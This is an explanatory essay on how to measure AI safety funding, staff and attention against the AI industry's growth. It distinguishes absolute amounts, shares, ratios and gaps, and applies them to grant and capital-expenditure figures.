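# Absolute and relative measures of AI safety resources during the AI boom

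## Two different claims about AI safety resources

AI safety is work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes studying why AI models behave as they do, testing whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, developing methods to keep them under human control, and designing rules for the companies that build them. The money, staff and attention for this work have mostly grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. AI as a whole has grown very fast over the same period. According to the OECD, AI firms received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, up from 30% in 2022.

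Some people say that AI safety has lost resources during the AI boom, while others say that its share of all AI resources has fallen. These claims sound alike, but either can be true while the other is false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

### What AI safety work is, who pays for it and who does it

AI safety research has no universally accepted definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a group at Georgetown University that tracks scientific publishing, uses a very broad one. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the field's prominent research clusters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a narrower definition in the company survey behind its *AI Safety Index* (2026),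 a report card on AI companies. The survey covers teams that study topics such as dangerous capabilities, the inner workings of models, and ways to control a model that might misbehave. The institute also asks companies to separate this long-range research from immediate product safety, such as stopping users from talking a chatbot out of its rules.

Estimates vary considerably with the definition of safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) put safety at 6.4% of the papers at ten AI conferences in 2025, while *Brainrot* (2026), using a different definition and list of conferences, put it at about 12%.

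The other side of the comparison is capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do and the work of extending it. The line between safety and capabilities is blurry. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) points out that technology companies would argue that safety is built into their ordinary work. Some researchers also hold that one has to build advanced AI to learn how to protect against it. If they are right, some capabilities spending is also safety spending, and any figure that counts each dollar as only one or the other will be inaccurate.

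Foundations, rich individuals, governments and AI companies all fund AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave over $100 million to the Georgetown center that houses ETO, so a major safety funder also pays for some of the counting. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) names employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation (OpenAI's nonprofit arm) and individual donors such as Moskovitz as current funders. He suspects that the individual donors' fortunes also depend heavily on AI. Among governments, Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States launched its own institute that November. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

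Much of the published research comes from universities and institutes. Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences top ETO's list for 2019 to 2024. Companies also publish, Google most of all, but keep some of their work private. A single grant to a university lab can appear as dollars in a count of money, as people in a count of staff, and as articles in a count of papers. Because these counts cover overlapping work, they cannot be added together.

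### Resources and how to measure them

"Safety resources" covers the money, staff, computing power and attention that AI safety receives. Each has its own units and its own traps.

Safety money comes as grants, company budgets and public programs. A grant usually begins as a commitment that the funder may pay out over several years, so the amount promised in a year can differ greatly from the amount spent that year. People most often compare safety money with capital expenditure on AI, which is what companies spend on long-lived assets, mainly data centers and chips.

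Staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one person employed full time, so two half-time researchers count as one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates FTEs for each research organization and adds them up. Computing power means researchers' use of chips to train and test models. Attention is the least precisely defined of the four resources, and can mean news stories, web searches, or the time and words that politicians give to a subject.

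A quantity in its own units, such as 100 people, is an absolute amount. A relative measure divides a safety quantity (the numerator) by another quantity (the denominator). If the denominator includes the numerator, the result is a share, such as safety papers divided by all AI papers. Otherwise, the result is a ratio. Safety grants divided by what companies spend on data centers is a ratio, because the grants are not part of that spending. Calling it "safety's share" would wrongly suggest that both come from a common budget.

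### The two claims, stated exactly

"Safety resources fell" means that the absolute amount of a named resource, such as dollars, people or papers, was smaller at a later date than at an earlier one. "Safety resources shrank as a share of AI" means that safety made up a smaller proportion of a named total at the later date. Checking the first claim requires a resource, a definition of safety and two dates. Checking the second also requires a total, such as the research staff of one company or the papers at a conference, because "AI" alone does not specify one.

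A hypothetical company starts with 50 safety researchers on a research staff of 500, or 10%. Some years later, it could be in any of four positions.

| | Safety's share rises | Safety's share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff grows | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
| Safety staff shrinks | 40 of 200 (20%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |

Most of the confusion arises when a company's safety staff grows more slowly than its total staff, so that the number of safety researchers rises while their share falls. Suppose a company goes from 50 safety researchers in a staff of 500 to 100 in a staff of 2,000. Its press office can accurately announce that safety staff has doubled, even though critics are also right that safety's share of staff has halved, from 10% to 5%.

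At the same company, the gap between the total number of researchers and the number working on safety grew from 450 to 1,900. The marginal share, which is the fraction of added resources that went to safety, was 50 of 1,500 researchers, or about 3%. The gap can widen even when safety's share of the total rises. At the company that ends with 100 safety researchers out of 800, the gap grew from 450 to 700.

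Real cases fill most of the table. Amount and share both rose at the conferences that *Whose Safety?* covers, where the number of safety papers grew from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Both fell in the public statements on AI of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers focused on risk, but Kraus found that its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety", so by that word count both the amount and the share are zero.

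It is unusual for the amount to shrink while the share grows, and the most likely cause would be a crash. Chen asks how probable it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how much safety funding would be lost as well. If the companies cut their spending faster than donors cut theirs, safety funding would fall while its share rose. The share can also stay flat while the amount grows. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety articles grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 but remained at about 2% of all AI research, because the rest of AI research was growing too.

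### Why habituation enters the argument

Habituation occurs when a response weakens because the same kind of stimulus keeps recurring, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Applied to AI, the idea is that each jump in capability provokes a weaker safety response than the one before.

Alarm is hard to measure directly, but grants, hiring and news coverage leave dated records that can be compared with the release dates of new models. Grants and hiring also cost money, which makes them better evidence of concern than a speech. This explains the interest in safety resources, but the result depends on which claim one tests. The same year's grants can grow in amount while falling as a share, so the response can look as if it is holding up by the first measure and fading by the second.

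A decline can also have other causes. The G7's change of tone appears to fit habituation, since the group voiced worry in the months after ChatGPT's release and talked of prosperity two years later. Kraus attributes the change mainly to the Trump administration's influence, and also to rivalry with China, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. Only the last of these resembles habituation, and even then people may have learned from experience rather than become desensitized. It is harder to work out what evidence would distinguish these explanations than to establish that a number fell.

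### Pledges, resources and results

Much of the talk of a retreat from safety is about promises rather than resources. The clearest example is the Future of Life Institute's report card of July 2026. Seven outside reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, no company scored above a D+.

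The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, and that commitment depends on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently.

None of this shows what the four companies spend on safety. A company could double its safety staff in the same month that it makes its pause pledge conditional. Readers cannot tell from the report card whether any of them did, because the reviewers graded practices rather than budgets and the companies disclosed very little. When surveyed about the approximate number of full-time-equivalent staff on their technical safety teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only the Chinese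 company Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", which was for a team working on immediate product safety. Outsiders therefore cannot use the survey to work out what share of the research staff works on safety at most of the companies.

Funding promises need the same care. When the Future of Life Institute asked how OpenAI would keep very advanced AI controllable, the company's answer included a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to two areas, curing disease and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to follow within a year. This is a commitment, not yet spending, and an unstated share of it is for curing disease, which has nothing to do with AI safety.

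Spending more does not guarantee more safety. One reviewer objected to companies that rely mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, arguing that "detection is not prevention". If that is right, a company that doubles its interpretability team gains little protection. A cheap safeguard may also do more good than an expensive research program.

The grades are a poor proxy for resources. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that its evidence makes it hard to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes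 companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to treat the grades with caution, but they cast much less doubt on the finding about the pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the companies' published frameworks.

### How writers slide from one claim to the other

In the headline of its 2024 story on the Georgetown data, Semafor said a new study had found "little research" on AI safety. "Little" describes an amount, but the evidence was a share, the 2% of AI research that dealt with safety. The same article reported that safety papers had more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, so a reader who saw only the headline would have guessed wrong about whether safety research was growing. ETO distinguished the two measures in its own summary, saying that safety research was growing fast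 but was still a very small share of AI research.

A writer can shift from an absolute claim to a relative one within two sentences. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) first says that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, then calls investment in safety roles "a rounding error" beside the money that goes into more powerful systems. Both claims may well be true, but the unit changes from people to money, and neither claim is about change over time. A small number today is compatible with every position in the table above, including the one where amount and share have both been rising for years.

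Two Axios articles from 2026 make different claims about AI safety resources, and both can be true. In September, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that safety might never catch up with the commercial race, and cited more than $7 trillion of expected spending on AI over five years. It gave no figure for safety, so the ratio between the two cannot be calculated from the article. Three weeks later, Axios published *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Campaign money can be large by the standards of an election and still be tiny compared with $7 trillion.

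## The arithmetic of amounts, shares and gaps

Let S be the amount of safety resources in a given year, A the resources of the AI industry as a whole in the same units, and s = S/A safety's share. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln s = ln S − ln A

The equation holds in every year, so one can subtract an earlier year's version from a later one:

change in ln s = change in ln S − change in ln A

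When growth is measured as the change in a logarithm, the growth of safety's share equals the growth of safety resources minus the growth of industry resources. The share therefore falls whenever safety resources grow more slowly than industry resources, even if safety resources are growing quickly. For example, if safety resources grow by 50% a year and industry resources grow by 60%, safety's share falls.

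Suppose safety resources, measured in people or millions of dollars, rise from 100 to 200 while the industry total, which includes them, rises from 10,000 to 30,000. Safety's logarithmic growth is ln 2, or 0.69, and the industry's is ln 3, or 1.10. The difference of −0.41 is the logarithmic change in safety's share, equivalent to multiplying it by about two-thirds. The share therefore falls from 1% to 0.67% even though the amount doubles. Safety resources would have had to triple to 300 to keep their share at 1%.

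The logarithms are needed because subtracting ordinary percentage growth rates does not give the correct change in share. Safety grew by 100% and the industry by 200%, so subtraction gives −100%, which would mean the share fell to zero. Dividing the growth factors, 2 for safety and 3 for the industry, shows that the share fell to 2/3 of its earlier level, a fall of 33%. Subtraction is nearly correct for small changes. If safety grows by 5% and the industry by 8%, subtraction gives a fall of 3%, and the exact figure is 2.8%.

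If the growth in the example took four years, safety resources grew by about 19% a year and the industry by about 32%. At those rates, safety resources double every four years, but their share halves roughly every seven years.

### Gaps and marginal shares

The same example yields two more numbers, the gap and the marginal share.

| Measure | Before | After | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
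| Amount (S) | 100 | 200 | How much is there for safety work? |
| Share (S/A) | 1% | 0.67% | What part of the industry is safety? |
| Gap (A − S) | 9,900 | 29,800 | How much of the industry is not safety? |
| Marginal share (added S / added A) | n/a | 0.5% | What part of the growth went to safety? |

The gap is the least informative of these measures, though it sounds the most alarming. When the industry total includes safety, the gap is everything in the industry other than safety, so it widens whenever the rest of the industry grows. To keep the gap at 9,900 while the industry added 20,000 units, all 20,000 would have had to go to safety, making it 67% of the industry. Even if safety had grown sixfold, to 600, and doubled its share, the gap would still have widened to 29,400. A widening gap is almost inevitable in a booming industry, so on its own it is poor evidence of neglect.

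The marginal share is more useful because it shows the level the share is moving toward. In the example, 100 of the 20,000 added units went to safety, so the marginal share is 0.5%. The new share is a weighted average of the old share and the marginal share. The original 10,000 units make up a third of the new total and have a safety share of 1%, while the added 20,000 make up two-thirds and have a safety share of 0.5%, so the average is 0.67%. In a growing industry, the share therefore falls exactly when the marginal share is below it.

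Safety's future share depends on whether the marginal share or the growth rates stay constant. If safety keeps receiving 0.5% of all growth, its share will fall towards 0.5% but never below it. If instead the growth rates repeat, safety doubles again to 400 while the industry triples again to 90,000. The share is then 0.44% and the marginal share 0.33%, and both will approach zero if those rates continue. The two assumptions fit the past equally well, so a chart of a falling share is not enough to forecast that the share will approach zero.

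### When the industry shrinks

The growth identity also applies when the industry shrinks, so safety's share can rise without anyone doing more for safety. In the 80% crash that Chen asks about, the invented industry would fall from its peak of 30,000 to 6,000. If safety stayed at 200, its share would rise fivefold, from 0.67% to 3.3%.

Safety's share can rise even when its amount falls sharply. If the amount falls by half, back to 100, the share is 1.7%, higher than at any point in the boom. The gap also narrows, from 29,800 to 5,900. A lab that had just laid off half its safety researchers could truthfully report that safety's share of staff had risen.

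When the industry shrinks, as it does here, the marginal share is safety's share of the cuts. Safety lost 100 of the 24,000 units cut, or 0.4%. The marginal share becomes erratic when the industry's total barely changes. For example, if safety gained 100 units and other work lost 50, the industry would grow by 50 and the marginal share would be 200%.

A share can also change because the makeup of the group changes. The overall share of staff who work on safety rises when a company with a higher share than its rivals grows faster than they do, even if no company's own share changes.

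### Growth from a small base

Percentage growth makes small quantities look as if they are catching up quickly. In the invented example, the industry starts at a hundred times the size of safety, so growing the industry by 1% adds as many units as doubling safety.

Suppose safety had instead grown from 10 to 50. Its growth of 400% is twice the industry's 200%, and its share rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. But it gains only 40 units, fewer than the 100 it gained when it grew by 100%. Someone who saw only safety's growth rates in the two cases would wrongly conclude that this one added more safety work.

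Catching up also takes longer than one might expect from the growth rates. If safety resources now grew by 40% a year and the industry by 30%, safety's share would take about 37 years to rise from 0.67% to 10%.

Percentage growth from a small base is also sensitive to counting errors. In *Whose Safety?*, the number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, an increase of about 3,700%. If the search had missed another 34 papers in 2020 and none in 2025, the true increase would be about 1,800%. The same error would change the number of papers added by less than 3%. Because percentage growth is calculated from the starting value, organizations or fields that start small tend to have the highest growth rates for arithmetical reasons alone. According to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, most authors regard a correlation between two quantities as spurious or at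 least problematic when one is used to calculate the other.

### Shares and ratios

So far S/A has been a share, because the industry's total includes safety. The growth identity also applies to ratios of separate amounts, such as safety grants to data center spending, because it involves only a numerator and a denominator. Much else differs between shares and these ratios.

The shares of all the parts add up to 100%, so no share can exceed that, and if one part's share rises, another's must fall. Ratios don't have these limits. Safety grants and data center spending could both triple, leaving their ratio unchanged, and safety grants could in principle exceed data center spending.

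When safety is small, its share of the whole industry is almost the same as its ratio to the rest of the industry. In the starting year of the example, the two figures are 1% and 1.01%. They diverge as safety grows. If half of a company's researchers work on safety, safety's share is 50%, but the ratio of safety to other researchers is 1 to 1, or 100%. Botanists face the same choice when they compare roots with the whole plant or with its leaves. *Pitfalls and Possibilities in the Analysis of Biomass Allocation Patterns in Plants* notes that critics of fractions object that the part affects both the numerator and the denominator. For example, if that company doubled its safety staff, safety's share would rise only from 50% to 67%, because the total would grow too.

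Chemists distinguish further between kinds of ratio. IUPAC's *ratio* (2014), an entry in the international chemistry union's glossary, restricts the word to comparisons of different components in the same system, such as safety researchers and capabilities researchers at one company. IUPAC's *relative* (2014) covers comparisons of the same kind of quantity in different systems, preferably for the same component, such as British and American safety spending. Comparing philanthropic safety grants with corporate data center spending fits neither definition well, because both the components and the systems differ.

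Such a ratio can still convey scale ("so many cents of safety grants for each $100 of data centers"), and its trend shows which of the two is growing faster. It cannot show how anyone divided a budget, and a fall in it does not mean that money moved from safety to data centers, because no one controlled both sums. The ratio also has no natural level, since how much safety research a data center needs depends on what runs inside it.

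Some comparisons mix units, such as safety researchers per billion dollars of AI investment. The entry *ratio* in Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the term only for two quantities of the same kind, so this figure is not strictly a ratio. One can still track its growth but not calculate a gap, because dollars can't be subtracted from people. Its value also changes with inflation and exchange rates, even if nothing else changes.

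Even a genuine share is ambiguous, because it can rise in different ways. In the starting year of the invented example, the industry could raise safety's share from 1% to 2% by hiring 102 more safety researchers, by moving 100 researchers over from other work, or by laying off 5,000 people who do other work. The layoffs would add no safety research. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* (Berrie, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), a paper on causal diagrams in health research, distinguishes the effect of adding to one part, which enlarges the whole, from the effect of expanding one part at the expense of another while the whole stays fixed. It also warns that many combinations of components can produce the same total or ratio, and that these combinations may have different effects. The claim that "a higher safety share makes AI safer" is therefore incomplete until someone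 specifies how the share rose.

### Pearson's warning about shared denominators

Comparing two shares or ratios creates a further problem. In 1897 Karl Pearson warned the Royal Society that dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity will make them appear correlated. Pearson had recently developed the standard correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship.

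*Big Macs and Eigenfactor Scores* (West, Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2009) quotes Pearson's example of a biologist who receives groups of bones, each supposedly from one skeleton. To check, he divides the lengths of the thigh bone and the shin bone in each group by the length of the upper arm bone, and looks for a correlation between the two ratios. Pearson calculated that he would find one of about 0.4 to 0.5 even if someone had grouped the bones at random, because a long arm bone makes both ratios small even when the thigh and shin bones are unrelated. Pearson called this "spurious correlation". The biologist W. F. R. Weldon, who had made the mistake with measurements of crustaceans, conceded that it accounted for nearly half of the correlation he had observed.

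The size of the effect depends on how much each quantity varies. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives an approximate formula for two uncorrelated numerators and an unrelated denominator:

ρ = v₃² / √[(v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)]

Here ρ is the spurious correlation, v₁ and v₂ are the coefficients of variation of the numerators (standard deviation divided by mean), and v₃ is that of the denominator. If all three are equal, ρ is 0.5, which is where Pearson's figure for bones comes from. If the denominator varies three times as much as each numerator, ρ is 0.9. AI investment has grown so fast that using it as the denominator is close to a worst case.

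The following invented figures show what can happen over four years. They compare safety grants with umbrella sales.

| Year | Safety grants ($ million) | Umbrellas sold (thousands) | AI investment ($ million) | Grants per $1,000 of AI investment | Umbrellas per $1 million of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 50 | 10,000 | $9.80 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 106 | 55 | 20,000 | $5.30 | 2.75 |
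| 3 | 94 | 55 | 30,000 | $3.13 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 102 | 50 | 40,000 | $2.55 | 1.25 |

Grants and umbrellas have exactly zero correlation with each other, and neither is correlated with AI investment. After both are divided by AI investment, the correlation between them, shown in the last two columns, is above 0.99. Nobody would conclude from this that donors respond to rain, but if the second series were news stories about AI risk, the same chart would look like strong evidence that public concern and safety funding were fading together, as habituation would predict, even though both had stayed roughly level while investment quadrupled.

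Statisticians still disagree about how to describe the problem. Berrie and colleagues call it a "tautological association" and argue that the correlation is not an error. Income per person and carbon dioxide emissions per person do move together, partly because both are divided by population. The mistake is to credit the correlation to some other cause. This seems the better description. In the example, safety grants per dollar of AI investment did fall alongside umbrellas per dollar, and it would be wrong to explain this by anything other than the growth of investment.

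The effect also requires a denominator that varies. *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* (Tomova, Walmsley and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 datasets on how people divide the 24 hours of a day and another 10,000 on how they divide their calories, whose total varies from person to person, then tried to recover the effects on blood sugar built into the data. Dividing by 24 hours did no harm because it rescales every figure by the same factor. Dividing by total calories biased the estimates in every scenario, and adjusting for the total as well improved them only when the true relationship was linear. By the same logic, dividing every year's safety grants by AI investment in 2022 would be harmless, but dividing each year's grants by that year's investment is not.

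Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, complained that researchers had largely ignored such warnings. The usual remedy is to stop dividing. *Ratios* (2007) uses the example of storks and babies, which may appear related if one divides both by the number of women. The accepted method is to predict the number of babies from the number of women, then check whether adding the number of storks improves the prediction. One could likewise predict safety grants from AI investment and check whether adding news coverage improves the prediction, but with only four or five annual figures since ChatGPT's release, the answer would be very uncertain.

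Plotting a ratio against its own denominator can mislead in a similar way. If safety grants stay constant, a chart of grants per dollar of AI investment against AI investment must slope downwards, and on logarithmic scales the slope is exactly −1. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* applies the same result to rates of evolution plotted against time. In the invented example where safety doubles and the industry triples, the slope is about −0.37. A downward slope therefore shows only that grants grew more slowly than investment, which was already clear from the growth identity.

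Absolute amounts can also produce misleading correlations. West and colleagues describe a converse problem that Yule pointed out about a decade after Pearson. Multiplying two unrelated rates by the same population produces correlated totals. Their example is the price of a Big Mac and the average hourly wage in 22 countries, both in local currency. The correlation is 0.99, mostly because prices and wages are both much larger numbers in some currencies than in others. Yet a worker in Denmark could earn the price of a Big Mac in seven minutes, while one in China needed nearly two hours. Likewise, a close correlation between safety spending and AI investment would not be evidence that safety was keeping its share. If both rise in a straight line, safety spending from 100 to 200 and AI investment from 10,000 to 30,000, their correlation is exactly 1, but safety's share falls by a third.

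## Money: the same grants against different measures of AI spending

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The head of its AI safety grantmaking reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

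If the 2026 total comes to exactly $1 billion, these grants will have grown 2.1-fold in 2025 and 2.85-fold in 2026. The usual measures of AI have grown at very different rates, some slower than the grants and some faster, so whether the grants have risen relative to AI depends on the measure used.

### Four denominators

The first measure is capital expenditure. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Their guidance to investors for 2026 totals $720 billion to $740 billion, and they had spent over $515 billion of that by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

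There are several competing data series for venture investment. Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, counted $114 billion for AI companies in 2024 and $211 billion in 2025, according to Çelebi's *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (2026). Its competitor CB Insights counted $495.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

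S&P Global, a financial data company, has a narrower series for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Struta (2025) puts investment in generative AI companies at $37.2 billion in 2024. These companies raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, which S&P Global (2026) describes as about double the total for 2025. That implies roughly $109 billion for 2025.

The last denominator is the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026.

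The table compares each year's grants with that year's spending or investment, or with the two companies' annualized revenue as of the end of the year (as of August for 2026).

| Denominator | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Grants per $100 of it | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, four companies | $251bn | $416bn | $730bn (middle of guidance) | 6.7¢, 8.4¢, 13.7¢ | Up 26% | Up 62% |
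| Venture investment, all AI | $114bn | $211bn | 2.8 times 2025 (nine months) | 14.7¢, 16.6¢, about 17¢ | Up 13% | About flat (up 2%) |
| Venture investment, generative AI | $37bn | about $109bn | $218bn (first half only) | 45¢, 32¢, unknown | Down 29% | Unknown |
| Annualized revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | $6.5bn | $30bn | $105bn | $2.58, $1.17, $0.95 | Down 55% | Down 19% |

All four rows are ratios rather than shares. Over the two years, the ratio of grants to capital expenditure doubled and the ratio of grants to revenue fell by almost two-thirds. Someone could accurately cite the first row to show that safety is catching up, or the last to show that it is falling behind. Even though the ratio of grants to capital expenditure has doubled, the gap between them is growing: capital expenditure exceeded the grants by about $251 billion in 2024 and will exceed them by about $729 billion in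 2026.

### How far the signs can be trusted

The ratio of grants to capital expenditure still rises after most corrections. Amazon's total includes warehouses, trucks and a satellite network, and Platformonomics criticizes analysts for often attributing all of it to the company's cloud business. Counting only Amazon's cloud spending removes about $38 billion from the 2025 figure and reduces that year's rise in the ratio from 26% to 22%. Data from a second source also imply a rise. The grants grew by 109% in 2025, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted a growth rate of 72% a year to the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. For 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives a figure of over $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level.

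The part of this spending unrelated to AI is harder to correct for, because the companies do not disclose how much goes to AI, and Google's data centers also run Search and YouTube. If AI's share has grown, spending on AI has grown faster than the totals in the table. But between 2024 and 2026 the grants grew about six-fold and total capital expenditure about three-fold, so the ratio of grants to AI capital expenditure fell only if AI's share more than doubled. For that to happen, AI must have accounted for less than half of the four companies' capital expenditure in 2024, which is possible but seems unlikely, since they were already building mainly for AI.

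Venture investment is a much less reliable denominator. In 2025, the ratio rose when measured against investment in all AI companies but fell when measured against generative AI alone, so the direction of the change depends on whether robotics and chip companies are included. For 2026, the grants and the CB Insights figure for all AI have grown at almost the same rate, so a few deals could determine whether the ratio rises or falls. OpenAI raised $132 billion in those nine months and Anthropic raised $95 billion, together accounting for 46% of all AI venture investment, while the number of AI deals fell by 21%.

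AI funding also slowed in the third quarter, when CB Insights counted $103 billion, about half the average of the first two quarters. Crunchbase's figure is almost identical, at $102 billion out of $159 billion in total venture funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, the ratio for the whole year will probably be somewhat higher than in 2025.

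The providers do not always agree so closely. The OECD, using data from the firm Preqin, reports that generative AI companies raised $35.3 billion in 2025, about a third of what S&P Global's figures imply. A ratio that takes its first year from one series and its last year from the other would be worthless.

The result also depends on the starting year. In the OECD series, venture investment in all AI companies was $257.3 billion in 2021, fell to $123.6 billion in 2023 and recovered to $258.7 billion in 2025. To have the same ratio of grants to AI investment in 2025 as in 2021, a funder had to increase its grants by only about 0.5%, but to match its 2023 ratio it had to more than double them.

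The fall in grants relative to revenue is the most consistent result in the table, but its size depends on which revenue figure is used for each year. The grants are yearly totals, while annualized revenue is measured at a point in time. The table uses revenue at the end of each year. At the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the two companies' annualized revenue was $2.1 billion, $6.5 billion and $30 billion. Using those figures, the grants are 8%, 5.4% and 3.3% of revenue. These ratios are three to five times as high as those in the table, but they also fall in both years.

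### The dispute over OpenAI's revenue

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. A few weeks later, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that it was $50 billion by the company's own accounting. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* gives the same figure and attributes it to a person familiar with what OpenAI told investors.

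The difference comes from sales through cloud providers. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies.

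The $105 billion in the table is not directly affected, because You and Bye used OpenAI's own lower count (just over $40 billion in August) and added $65 billion for Anthropic. Using either September figure for OpenAI instead lowers the ratio further. The grants equal 0.87% of combined revenue if OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion and 0.74% if it is $70 billion, compared with 1.17% in 2025.

But the total still mixes two methods, and the mix has changed. Anthropic, whose method counts more of each sale, accounted for $9 billion of the $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $65 billion of the $105 billion in August. Part of the combined growth may therefore come from Anthropic's larger share.

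One can test this by putting both companies on the same basis:

- Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue would be about 40% higher, going by the two September figures. If that was also true in January, the ratio falls by about 10% between 2025 and 2026, roughly half as much as in the table.
- Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's revenue would be lower by an unknown amount. If it shrank by the same proportion as OpenAI's did (from 70 to 50, or 29%), the ratio also falls by about 10%.
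- For the ratio not to fall at all, OpenAI's method would have to remove about half of Anthropic's revenue on both dates.

The ratio of grants to revenue very likely fell from 2025 to 2026 however the dispute is resolved, though the fall may be only half as large as it looks. The grant total is a bigger uncertainty. "Over $1 billion" could turn out to be $1.23 billion, which would keep the ratio to August's revenue at its 2025 level, but revenue could also grow in the last four months of the year.

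### What counts as a safety grant

The comparisons so far use the funder's own total. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, puts the funder's 2024 AI safety grants at $63.6 million, 38% of the $168 million the funder reports.

The two figures measure different things. McAleese counts work on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and relies on a public database of grants. The funder's total explicitly includes security and fieldbuilding. It may also include grants that were not yet in the database when McAleese did his count.

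Either definition is reasonable if used consistently. Combining McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024 with the funder's $351 million for 2025 makes grants appear to have grown 5.5-fold in a year instead of 2.1-fold. It also reverses the trend whose direction seemed most certain in the table, making the ratio of grants to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have risen by 20%, when the funder's own series shows a fall of 55%.

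A broader definition of AI safety funding need not change the trend much. Coefficient Giving also funds biosecurity, some of which concerns the use of AI to design dangerous pathogens. It gave $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 up to the time of its announcement. Adding all the biosecurity funding raises each year's total by between 15% and 19%. The only ratio that changes direction is the one to venture investment in all AI, which falls 1% between 2025 and 2026 instead of rising 2%.

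### Promises and payments

The grants in the table are commitments, while the capital expenditure is money that the companies have spent or expect to spend within the year. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that might misbehave. It also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which employs You and Bye and so supplies some of the revenue data used here. Together, the two grants add $138 million to 2026 if they are counted in full that year, or about $58 million if they are spread evenly over their terms.

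McAleese noticed the same effect in earlier data. Open Philanthropy's annual grant totals varied widely, partly because it made large multi-year awards, such as a 2021 grant of $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. A year without such an award looks like a cut in funding even if the recipients are spending at a steady rate.

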